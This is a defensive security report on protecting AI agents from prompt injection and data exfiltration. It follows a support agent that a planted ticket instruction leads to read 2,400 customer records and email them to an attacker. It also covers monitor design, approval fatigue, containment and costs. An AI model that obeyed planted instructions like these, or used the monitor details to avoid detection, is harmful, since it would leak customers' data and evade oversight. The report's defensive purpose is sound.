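The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so text planted there cannot influence it directly. A support agent's request comes from the ticket, which may itself be the attack, so the company would have to give the reviewing model a written description of the agent's job to use in place of the user's request.

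### From observation to blocking

Ben Naim sorts alerts into three levels of severity:

- **Information only.** The agent did something new, but a known change explains it, such as a renamed table. The software logs the event.
- **Attack attempt.** The agent departed from its baseline, but the data did not get out. An analyst reviews the case in the morning.
- **Active exfiltration.** One agent shows at least three deviations within a short time, and the transfer is under way or complete. The software wakes an analyst.

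The middle level depends on the outcome rather than the danger. If a block stops the support agent's theft, the case waits until morning, even though other agents can still read the planted ticket. Ben Naim advises checking other agents for similar alerts in the past hour, but software should do this immediately.

He recommends observing the agent first, then turning on alerts, then blocking the most serious pattern, and later the middle level too. Blocking the most serious pattern requires evaluating all three deviations before the data leaves. This is possible in the example because the mail tool can measure the message before sending it. A sensor that records the email on its way out would be too late to block it.

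After observing sessions and before blocking anything, a company should run each rule in shadow mode, as PayPal does with spending limits. A baseline fits the sessions it came from, so only new sessions can show how often the rule would interrupt ordinary work. Someone has to review each action the rule would have blocked, because the number of blocks does not show how many were right. Anthropic reports that about 10% of one customer's sessions included a block and cites this as evidence that its check is useful, but some of those blocks may have been mistakes.

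Ben Naim gives no figures for when to move a rule forward. The thresholds below are one possible set for the support agent, assuming its owner accepts one wrong block a month.

| Measure | Start blocking | Return to shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks | None in 3,600 harmless sessions | Three in one week |
| Staged thefts in a test environment | The rule catches 29 of 29 | The rule misses one in a monthly repeat |
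| Agent version, model and tools | Unchanged during the trial | Any change that old tickets have not tested |
| Ability to reverse a block | The owner can release a held email within 15 minutes | Releases regularly take longer |

At 40 sessions a day, one wrong block a month is one in 1,200 sessions. The company needs 3,600 sessions without a mistake to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, by the calculation used earlier for reads of the customer table. That takes 90 days. Replaying old tickets can shorten the wait, and a rule that only holds an email for review can start sooner because its mistakes do less harm.

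Catching all 29 staged thefts gives 95% confidence that the rule catches at least 90% of similar thefts, since a rule with a lower detection rate would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time. It gives no such confidence about other kinds of theft. The weekly limit on wrong blocks allows for chance variation. If the true rate is one wrong block a month, three would occur in a week by chance only about once in eleven years.

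The company also has to decide what happens when the check itself fails. PayPal's DLP check fails closed, but if the support agent's mail check did the same for every message, customers would get no replies during an outage. A compromise is to fail closed only when the session has read customer records or the recipient is not the ticket's author.

### Asking a person to approve

A company can instead have a person approve doubtful actions, but this works poorly when requests are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers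 refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. However, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend in reviews of code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% approved more over time. The reviewers might have learned that the code was good, but the paper's analysis of their comments suggests that habituation is more likely.

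Tired users also turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, advises users not to give agents permanent authorisation (Europa Press, *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA*, 2026). A company that followed this advice by asking about every action would worsen the fatigue. It is better to grant narrow permissions that expire, such as permission to email the ticket's author until the session ends.

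People seem to pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that they read the plans.

The request also has to describe the action's effect. "Send an email through the approved gateway?" describes the support agent's theft accurately but gives a reviewer no reason to refuse. A better request would state that the agent has just read 2,400 customer records and that the recipient did not write the ticket. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen of this kind, which links each request to the earlier actions and their combined effect.

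A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends inserting harmless but incorrect proposals, which the software blocks if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers approve nearly all of these test proposals, the agent is in practice unsupervised, even if company policy requires review.

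### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools

All these controls assume that planted text can reach an agent that is able to send data out. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that developers should remove that combination. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for the text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to build agents on this principle:

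| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never reads their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the contents of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Falsify the result for its own document |
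| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and models without tools process the untrusted text | Change the contents of a planned message |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer, if it is in the retrieved data |

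The second pattern would have prevented the support agent's theft. The agent's plan would have been to read the ticket, write a response and email it to the ticket's author. The planted instruction could not have made the agent query the customer table or change the recipient. It could have changed the reply, but the agent would have read only the attacker's own ticket. If the plan included an account lookup, the ticketing software would have to supply the customer number, because otherwise the planted text could name another customer. This protection works from the first session and does not depend on a model detecting the attack.

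Tracking data flow can make the restriction more precise. When an agent writes its program in advance, software can follow each value from its source to the tool that uses it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite a system by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) that extracts this flow explicitly. A company could then require that a customer's balance go only to that customer. Broad rules would block a lot of legitimate work, though, judging by the many false alarms from FIDES.

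The main drawback of these designs is that they are less flexible. An agent with a fixed plan cannot add a step when a ticket turns out to involve both a damaged parcel and a double charge. A developer can write several plans and let a model without tools choose one, and a person can handle tickets that fit none of them. The company can use its records to estimate the share of tickets people would handle. If 42 of the last 840 tickets needed a step outside every plan, that share would be 5%. The choice of design also matters, since Sharma and colleagues found that two almost equally strict defences differed widely in the tasks they completed.

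Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. A coding agent has to read an error message before it can decide what to do next, so it cannot plan every step in advance. Companies also cannot rebuild agents they rent, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Most of the patterns offer little protection against misuse by an authorised user or against accidental oversharing.

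If an agent has one job, as the support agent does, the company should therefore redesign it first and use detection for the risks that remain. For rented and general-purpose agents, the company has to rely more on limited permissions and detection. The AEPD's guidance on agents also favours governance and design over checks at the final stage, according to the law firm Letslaw.

### Containing a leak

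When an attack gets through, the order of the response matters. The steps below combine Ben Naim's and Dehghantanha's procedures and apply them to the support agent.

1. **Revoke the agent's credentials.** This stops further queries, including those from other sessions or from anyone who has copied the credentials. Some access tokens remain valid until they expire, so the company should also block the agent's network traffic and freeze its outgoing mail queue. If several agents share an account, revoking it interrupts them all.
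2. **Stop its sessions.** Investigators should copy the agent's memory and working files before anyone deletes the machine it runs on. They also need to isolate the planted ticket, or the agent will read it again after a restart.
3. **Preserve the logs.** The company should extend the retention period for the session's text and copy the records to a place the agent cannot change. These include the documents the agent retrieved and any approvals people gave.
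4. **Establish what left.** The query log limits the exposure in this session to 2,400 customers, and the text of the email shows what the attacker received about each one. Investigators should then search for the same instruction in other tickets and check what other data the agent accessed.
5. **Notify the people and authorities concerned.** The company's legal and data protection staff determine which deadlines apply.

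Software could carry out the first two steps automatically, but false alarms would shut down healthy agents. Dehghantanha describes a milder quarantine in which the agent can continue to draft but needs a person's approval to send anything. He also recommends running regular drills to measure the time to containment and turning each incident into a test that later versions of the agent must pass.

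### What a regulator asks

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires a company to notify the regulator of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Letslaw, which summarised the rule in January 2026, notes an exception for breaches that are unlikely to pose a risk to people. If the company became aware when the support manager noticed the email at 10:42 on Tuesday, the deadline is 10:42 on Friday. Ben Naim gives a deadline of 60 days under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. A leak through an agent does not extend either deadline.

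In September 2026 the AEPD announced its first notification of a breach carried out with an AI agent. The agent belonged to the attacker. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, it logged in, searched the application for vulnerabilities on its own, and was then able to change personal data and access invoices. This account comes from the organisation that reported the breach, and the AEPD had not yet analysed it. The case is therefore weak evidence about leaks through a company's own agents, but the regulator's advice applies to those agents too.

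El Imparcial's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* reports four recommendations from Francisco Pérez Bes, the AEPD's deputy director. Organisations should explicitly include AI attacks in their risk analyses and review response times set for manual attacks. They should pay more attention to credentials, because an agent with excessive permissions can reach several services before anyone notices. Human supervision remains essential, but it needs support from detection and containment that are fast enough. The last two support tighter permissions and automatic blocking, though Pérez Bes made them in a blog post, not a binding decision.

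Notifying the AEPD rarely leads to an investigation. apd.cat's *2,765 data breaches reported in Spain in 2025* reports that the agency referred only 11 of that year's notifications for further investigation. But failing to prevent or notice a breach can be expensive. The AEPD fined the sports retailer Décimas €120,000 over a 2024 attack that exposed the data of more than 330,000 customers, according to apd.cat's *Décimas did not detect the data leak of 330,000 clients* (2026). The attackers used SQL injection, which the AEPD considered avoidable, and Décimas learned of the leak only when Spain's National Cybersecurity Institute told it the data was circulating online.

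## What each layer costs to run

Suppliers' fees can be a small part of the cost of layered defence. In the budget below, an organisation with 50 agents pays about $1,000 a month in fees, while checking the alerts could cost from $1,000 to $99,000. The controls also take engineering time, add delay, and block some work by mistake.

| Layer | Usage fees rise with | Engineering time | Added delay | Analyst time | Work wrongly blocked |
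|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLP | Amount of text scanned | Keeping rules and indexes current | Each request waits for the check | Depends on the rule | Refused or redacted requests |
| CNAPP | Number of servers, databases and stores | Reviewing and removing permissions | None from scans | Most findings can wait | Tasks that need a removed permission |
| Egress control | Hours of operation, then traffic | Maintaining allowlists and certificates | Each connection passes through the firewall | Low for an allowlist | Visits to new sites, and programs that decryption breaks |
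| Behavioural detection | Processors, logs or tokens, depending on the supplier | Adding session numbers and checking baselines after updates | About 3% to 8% with a kernel sensor, none from reading logs | Potentially the highest | None until it starts blocking |

Delay is the smallest concern for most agents. PayPal's gateway adds a median of 4 milliseconds to a request before any DLP check, so an agent that makes ten requests loses about 40 milliseconds. If a kernel sensor adds 8% to the running time of agents on 100 processors, the company needs at most about eight more processors. Users notice a delay mainly when the company holds a message or an answer for review.

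### A month of fees for 50 agents

The example organisation runs its agents in Amazon's cloud, in two zones (separate groups of data centres) so that one can fail. The other assumptions are:

- The agents complete 10,000 runs a day, or 300,000 in a 30-day month.
- Each run makes ten model calls and uses 20,000 tokens in total, which comes to 6 billion tokens a month. At four bytes per token, that is 24 GB of text.
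- The agents use 100 virtual processors, and 1,000 GB of traffic a month passes through the firewall.
- Each model call adds 2 KB to the cloud audit log, or 6 GB a month.
- The company keeps the full text and another 10 KB of names and sizes per run, which together make 27 GB of logs.

Google Cloud's *Sensitive Data Protection pricing* gives the price for scanning text from any source. AWS publishes the firewall's hourly and traffic rates and the price of Macie, its tool for finding sensitive files in storage. The prices for kernel sensors and AI activity detection come from AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty*, and the price for log collection comes from AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch*. For search and alerting, the security vendor UnderDefense reports Microsoft's list price for Sentinel, which gathers security logs. All are US list prices before tax.

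| Service | Monthly quantity | List price | Price as of | Monthly fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning prompts and answers | 22.4 GiB, the first free | $3.00 per GiB | 3 September 2026 | $64 |
| Finding sensitive stored files | 150 GB, the first free, in 15 storage buckets with 10 million files | $1.00 per GB, $0.10 per bucket, $0.01 per 100,000 files | 12 July 2026 | $152 |
| Firewall in two zones | 1,440 hours and 1,000 GB | $0.395 per hour, $0.065 per GB | 25 June 2026 | $634 |
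| Kernel sensors | 100 virtual processors | $1.50 each | 1 August 2026 | $150 |
| AI activity detection | 6 GB of log entries | $1.00 per GB | 1 August 2026 | $6 |
| Log collection | 27 GB | $0.50 per GB | 24 October 2026 | $14 |
| Search and alerting | 3 GB of names and sizes | $4.30 per GB | 20 October 2026 | $13 |

The total of about $1,030 a month excludes the configuration and permission checks in a CNAPP. Microsoft offers basic configuration checks free and bills its paid posture plan by the number of servers, databases, storage accounts and similar resources, so doubling an agent's runs would not raise the posture bill.

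The firewall accounts for most of the total, and 90% of its fee is hourly, so the fee hardly depends on traffic. AWS waives its charges for the gateway that connects private networks to the internet when the firewall sits next to it. For this organisation, the waiver saves $110 a month, which reduces the firewall's net cost to $524.

Decryption adds a second hourly charge. In Ireland, the rate of $0.489 per hour in each zone would add $704 a month, more than doubling the firewall's bill. AWS (2026) removed a further charge per gigabyte of decrypted traffic in February. In Amazon's separate European Sovereign Cloud, AWS charges €0.922 per hour and €0.056 per GB, so the same firewall without decryption would cost €1,384 a month instead of $634.

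Kernel sensors can save more than they cost. GuardDuty normally charges $1 per GB for the first 500 GB of network records it analyses each month, but waives the charge for machines that run its sensor. In one of AWS's examples, sensors on 16 virtual processors cost $24 a month and remove a $500 charge for analysing 500 GB of records. This report's example organisation would break even at 150 GB a month.

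Logs are cheap at this scale if the company keeps most of them out of the search tier. Microsoft recommends that tier for high-value records, such as identity logs and alerts, and a cheaper data lake for high-volume logs. Storage in the lake starts at $0.05 per GB. Putting all 27 GB in the search tier would raise that tier's fee from $13 to $116. The company could afford this, but not the fee for a hundred times the volume, even with Microsoft's discounts of up to 52% for companies that commit to a daily amount.

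### The price of reading prompts

AWS charges $6 in this budget to look for threats in AI activity, while Microsoft's equivalent would charge $4,800 for the six billion tokens in the same runs. *New innovations to protect custom AI applications with Defender for Cloud* (Shiran_H, 2025) gives Microsoft's list price as $0.0008 per 1,000 tokens from 1 August 2025.

GuardDuty reads short log entries about model calls, whereas Microsoft's service reads the prompts and answers. An Amazon customer can add Bedrock Guardrails to check the text itself for harmful content. AWS set the price of the Guardrails content filter at $0.15 per 1,000 text units in December 2024 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). Amazon counts up to 1,000 characters as one unit, so 24 GB is 24 million units and the filter would cost $3,600. Adding the $6 for GuardDuty brings the total to $3,606,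 which is much closer to Microsoft's price.

The price of finding personal data also varies widely. In Amazon's European cloud, the sensitive-information filter listed in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* costs about €0.17 per 1,000 text units, or roughly €4,100 for the same 24 GB that Google would scan for $64. The filters may differ in accuracy, so a company should test whether Amazon's finds enough extra data to justify the higher price. Amazon does not charge for word filters or pattern rules, such as a rule that detects card numbers.

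Token use is the usage assumption that changes these fees most:

| Tokens per run | Tokens per month | Google's scanning fee | Microsoft's threat detection fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.6 billion | $4 | $480 |
| 20,000 | 6 billion | $64 | $4,800 |
| 200,000 | 60 billion | $668 | $48,000 |

A coding agent that reads many files could easily use ten times as many tokens as a support agent. Much of that text is repeated from one model call to the next. If each of ten calls adds the same amount of new text and resends everything before it, only 10/55 (18%) of the total is new. A gateway that skips text it has already checked could therefore cut the scanning bill by about four-fifths. A customer whose managed service charges per token doesn't get this saving unless the supplier excludes repeated text.

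Sasidharan and colleagues report a volume of 200 billion tokens a day at PayPal. At Microsoft's list price, this would cost $160,000 a day, or about $125,000 with the largest advertised discount, 22% for paying in advance. These figures are hypothetical, because much of PayPal's traffic goes to models that Microsoft's service does not cover. Still, they show why a large company might host its own detection model, as PayPal does.

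### Analyst time

The behavioural detector in the earlier calculation raised 330 false alarms a day, and requiring a second, independent signal reduced that to 3.3. If each alarm takes 10 minutes of staff time, 330 alarms take 55 hours a day and 3.3 take about half an hour. The table adds two cases in which the two signals' false alarms overlap, and its costs are based on an assumed $60 per hour of staff time.

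| False alarms a day | Hours a day at 3 minutes each | At 10 minutes | At 30 minutes | Monthly cost at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 (behavioural detector alone) | 16.5 | 55 | 165 | $99,000 |
| 100 (both signals, full overlap) | 5 | 16.7 | 50 | $30,000 |
| 33 (both signals, some overlap) | 1.7 | 5.5 | 16.5 | $9,900 |
| 3.3 (both signals, independent) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 | $990 |

Handling 330 alerts a day takes about 14 analysts if each has 120 hours a month for the work. The number of false alarms affects the budget far more than any supplier's price. Halving the false-positive rate of the detector alone would save $49,500 a month, while halving every fee in the first budget would save about $500.

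Each company should replace the ten minutes with its own measurement, for example by timing its analysts on 50 alerts. Ten minutes cannot be the average for large security centres. The low end of Vallabhaneni and colleagues' estimate of alert volumes, which is based on surveys from 2023, is 10,000 a day. At ten minutes each, these would take 1,667 hours, or more than 200 analysts working eight-hour days. A centre of ordinary size must therefore close most alerts automatically, handle them in far less time or leave them unread. A behavioural product would add to these alerts, and some of its alarms might never reach a person.

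Software can shorten each investigation. In tests by Vallabhaneni and colleagues, SENTINEL-RL produced a written recommendation for an analyst a median of 6.3 seconds after the first suspicious event, with 60% of that time spent writing the explanation. An analyst still has to read the recommendation and decide. If a similar summary cut each investigation from ten minutes to three, 330 alarms a day would still take 16.5 hours, so reducing the number of alarms should come first.

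Requiring two signals also means that the company misses more attacks. In the earlier example, there are three attacks in a 30-day month. The detector alone catches 96% of them and the pair of signals catches 77%, so the pair misses about 0.58 more attacks a month. Checking every behavioural alarm costs $98,000 a month more than checking only the pairs, so it is worth doing only if a missed attack costs the company at least $98,000 ÷ 0.58, or about $170,000. With one attack every 100 days, the threshold would be $1.7 million. These figures overstate the benefit of checking every alarm, because they assume that analysts recognise one real alarm among about 3,400.

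### The whole monthly budget

Engineering time is harder to estimate. Suppose each of the 50 agents changes twice a month, and an engineer spends half an hour after each change checking the agent's permissions and baseline and replaying old tasks. That work takes 50 hours and costs $3,000 a month, about three times the suppliers' fees.

Blocking also creates work. If each run sends one message outside the company and an automatic check wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, the rate Anthropic measured on its staff's tool calls, the check would wrongly block 40 messages a day. If the agent finds another way in nine cases out of ten and a person spends five minutes on each of the remaining four, the company would lose 20 minutes a day, or $600 a month. This estimate leaves out the effect of delays on customers waiting for a reply.

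With 33 false alarms a day, the organisation would pay:

| Cost | Monthly amount |
|---|---|
| Suppliers' fees | $1,030 |
| Engineering time | $3,000 |
| Analyst time | $9,900 |
| Work wrongly blocked | $600 |
| Total | $14,530 |

The fees are 7% of the total, so a cheaper product would be a poor bargain if it raised twice as many false alarms or if nobody had time to maintain it.

### Adding a behavioural product

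An organisation can keep its tools and add a separate product, switch on AI modules in a suite it already has, or drop one layer to pay for another.

A separate product can cover agents on several clouds and may compare each agent with its own past behaviour, as ARMO's does. Palo Alto Networks' *Managed AIRS for AWS Pricing* gives a rough guide to the price of AI security products, listing $1.00 an hour for each firewall with premium support, or $1,440 a month for two, before charges for traffic and extra features. That product inspects traffic at a firewall, so a supplier of behavioural baselines may charge quite differently.

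The company would also have another console to watch and another set of records to connect. Storing a second copy of 27 GB of logs costs only $14 a month, but engineers have to attach the same session number to records from both products. Without that shared number, the earlier example produced about 165 false incidents a day instead of 3.3. At ten minutes each, the extra incidents would take 27 hours of analyst time a day.

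### Switching on modules in an existing suite

The modules are much easier to start. According to Shiran_H, a customer can enable Microsoft's AI threat detection with one click, without installing a sensor or changing the application. In one sample alert, a shop's chatbot disclosed a password. The alert includes the prompt, the model's answer with the password hidden, the user's identity and network address, and the data store the password came from. An analyst would otherwise have to collect these from several logs. The service also compares an application's usage with its history, mainly to find abuse that increases the bill.

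The announcement gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. The service supports text prompts to models hosted on Microsoft's own cloud but does not support connected AWS accounts, so the example organisation cannot use it for its agents. A customer may also need an Agent 365 licence to have its agents' tool calls monitored.

GuardDuty's AI module covers Amazon's model services. It looks for unusual model calls, the use of stolen credentials to run models and, with Guardrails, attempted prompt injection. It is worth turning on at $6 a month, but it would not normally inspect the support agent's database query or email, so it can supplement a behavioural baseline for each agent but not replace one.

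Both suppliers offer 30-day free trials, which are more useful than the suppliers' descriptions. Microsoft's trial ends early if a customer reaches 75 billion tokens, but an organisation like this one would use only 6 billion. During a trial, the organisation can count the false alarms on its own traffic, replay a few staged thefts and record how long each alert takes to check. It would also collect 300,000 runs, enough to measure a low false-positive rate with some confidence.

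A company can set the supplier a maximum false-positive rate based on its analysts' available time. If analysts have two hours a day for the new alerts and each alert takes ten minutes, they can check 12. With 10,000 runs a day, the false-positive rate can be at most 0.12%. The 3.3% calculated for TraceAegis is about 27 times that limit, so a detector like that would need to be combined with a second signal from the start.

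### Dropping a layer

Dropping an old layer would save little in fees. Turning off text scanning, the search for sensitive files and the firewall would save $850 a month, which pays for 14 hours of staff time. A company might save more by cancelling a DLP suite licensed for every employee, but that suite also protects data the company's agents never handle.

| Layer removed | What could go unseen in AI workloads | What else the company would lose |
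|---|---|---|
| DLP | A card number in an otherwise normal reply | Checks on employees' emails and uploads |
| CNAPP | An agent with access to tables it does not need | Warnings about public storage and unpatched servers |
| Egress control | An agent that contacts an unapproved site | Evidence that a hacked server is sending data out |
| Behavioural detection | A permitted query followed by an unusually large email | Little, if it monitors only agents |
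| Logs | The content and recipients of a leak | Records for investigations and audits |

Preventing losses outside AI is often the better reason to keep a layer. In December 2025 the maintainers of React, widely used software for building websites, disclosed a flaw called React2Shell that let attackers run code on servers. AWS reports that several organised groups began trying to exploit it within hours. An intruder who gets into a server this way typically opens a connection to an outside machine and starts sending data. The central firewall could block that connection, but a baseline of the support agent's behaviour would not cover the server. The fine against Décimas also followed an ordinary attack on a website.

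Some layers also serve legal or contractual duties. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, though it does not name particular products, and a company that removes a control may have to justify the decision to a regulator. The GDPR also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach, and without logs the company would struggle to establish in that time whose data had leaked. The payment card industry's security standard requires companies to allow only necessary outbound traffic from systems that hold card data. A behavioural detector that only raises alerts would not meet that requirement.

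A company can still remove a control that duplicates another. If two DLP products scan the same email with similar rules, the company can compare their results for a month. If one finds nothing that the other misses, the company can safely stop paying for the first.

### The case for consolidation

A company can keep all the layers while buying them from fewer suppliers. Palo Alto Networks' *Is AI a New Challenge for Cloud Security?* (2026) argues that separate tools for model access, prompts and data history can miss connections between their findings. In its example, a virtual machine open to the internet looks unimportant until someone notices that it runs a model trained on the company's code. Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an integrated suite, but the attack path from a support ticket to the customer table supports the argument.

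Consolidation can also lower costs. Some subscriptions to Google's security suite include sensitive data discovery at no extra charge, and AWS waives overlapping fees for the sensor and the firewall. Analysts have only one console to learn, and when an alert is unclear they know which team owns the tool. PayPal's gateway also records the cost of each request against the user or application that made it, so the company can charge the expense to the team responsible.

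The savings depend on the suite's products sharing their records. Two products with the same brand may still use different names for the same agent or lack a common session number. A buyer can test this by staging a theft and checking whether the query, the email and the permission warning appear in a single incident.

Relying on fewer suppliers also makes it more likely that several checks fail together, and it makes the company more vulnerable when a supplier moves a feature to another licence. The company can reduce this risk by keeping one control that works independently of the suite, such as a recipient check in its own mail tool. It should also keep a copy of its logs in a format that another product can read.

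### An order of adoption

The order below starts with measures that cost little and have the clearest effect, followed by those that depend on a low false-positive rate.

1. **Remove access the agents do not need.** Give each agent its own account, take away unused tables and limit whom it can email. This has no usage fee and raises no alarms. At half a day per agent, 50 agents take 25 working days.
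2. **Record each session.** Attach a session number to every model request and tool call, and store row counts, message sizes and recipients. The fees are under $30 a month, and every later step needs these records.
3. **Control where data can go.** Follow the order AWS suggests, from DNS filtering to the central firewall, with an allowlist for agents that use only a few sites. AWS leaves the search for externally shared storage until last, but a company whose agents write to shared folders should run that search now, because a leaked file may already be open to outsiders.
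4. **Scan what agents read and send.** Begin with free pattern rules and exact matching on the customer table. Add a paid classifier only if it finds more on the company's own data.
5. **Add simple behavioural rules.** For each agent with a steady job, write down its permitted tables, tools, recipients and message sizes, and run the rules in shadow mode. These would catch the support agent's theft without a new product.
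6. **Test learned baselines.** Run a suite's module and a separate product on the same traffic for a month, and buy one only if its false alarms fit the time analysts have.
7. **Block automatically.** Enforce each rule once its record in shadow mode is good enough.

The evidence is strongest for permissions and allowlists. Learned baselines have performed well in some tests and poorly in others, and no published test covers a company's ordinary traffic over a long period. A company with highly sensitive data and a large security team may still want to start the sixth step early, because collecting a baseline takes weeks.

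A small organisation should follow a different order. Suppose it completes 200 runs a day, rents most of its agents and has no security analyst. It should first limit which mailboxes and folders the agents can open, and turn on the provider's logs. It can then require approval before an agent emails a new recipient. Because there will be few approval requests, people are more likely to read them.

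The next services to add are the paid ones that cost little at low volume. At 20,000 tokens per run, the organisation uses 120 million tokens a month, or about 0.5 GB of text. That is within Google's free allowance for scanning, and Amazon's first 5 GB of logs each month are also free. Microsoft's AI threat detection would cost $96 a month if the models run on Microsoft's cloud. A firewall can wait, because it would cost at least $284 in a single zone and would not cover agents on a provider's servers.

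The organisation should add learned baselines last, if at all. A false-positive rate of 3.3% would produce six or seven false alarms a day, which would take someone with another job over an hour to check. A fixed rule needs less attention. For example, the organisation could block any session that reads more than 20 customer records until the agent's owner approves it.
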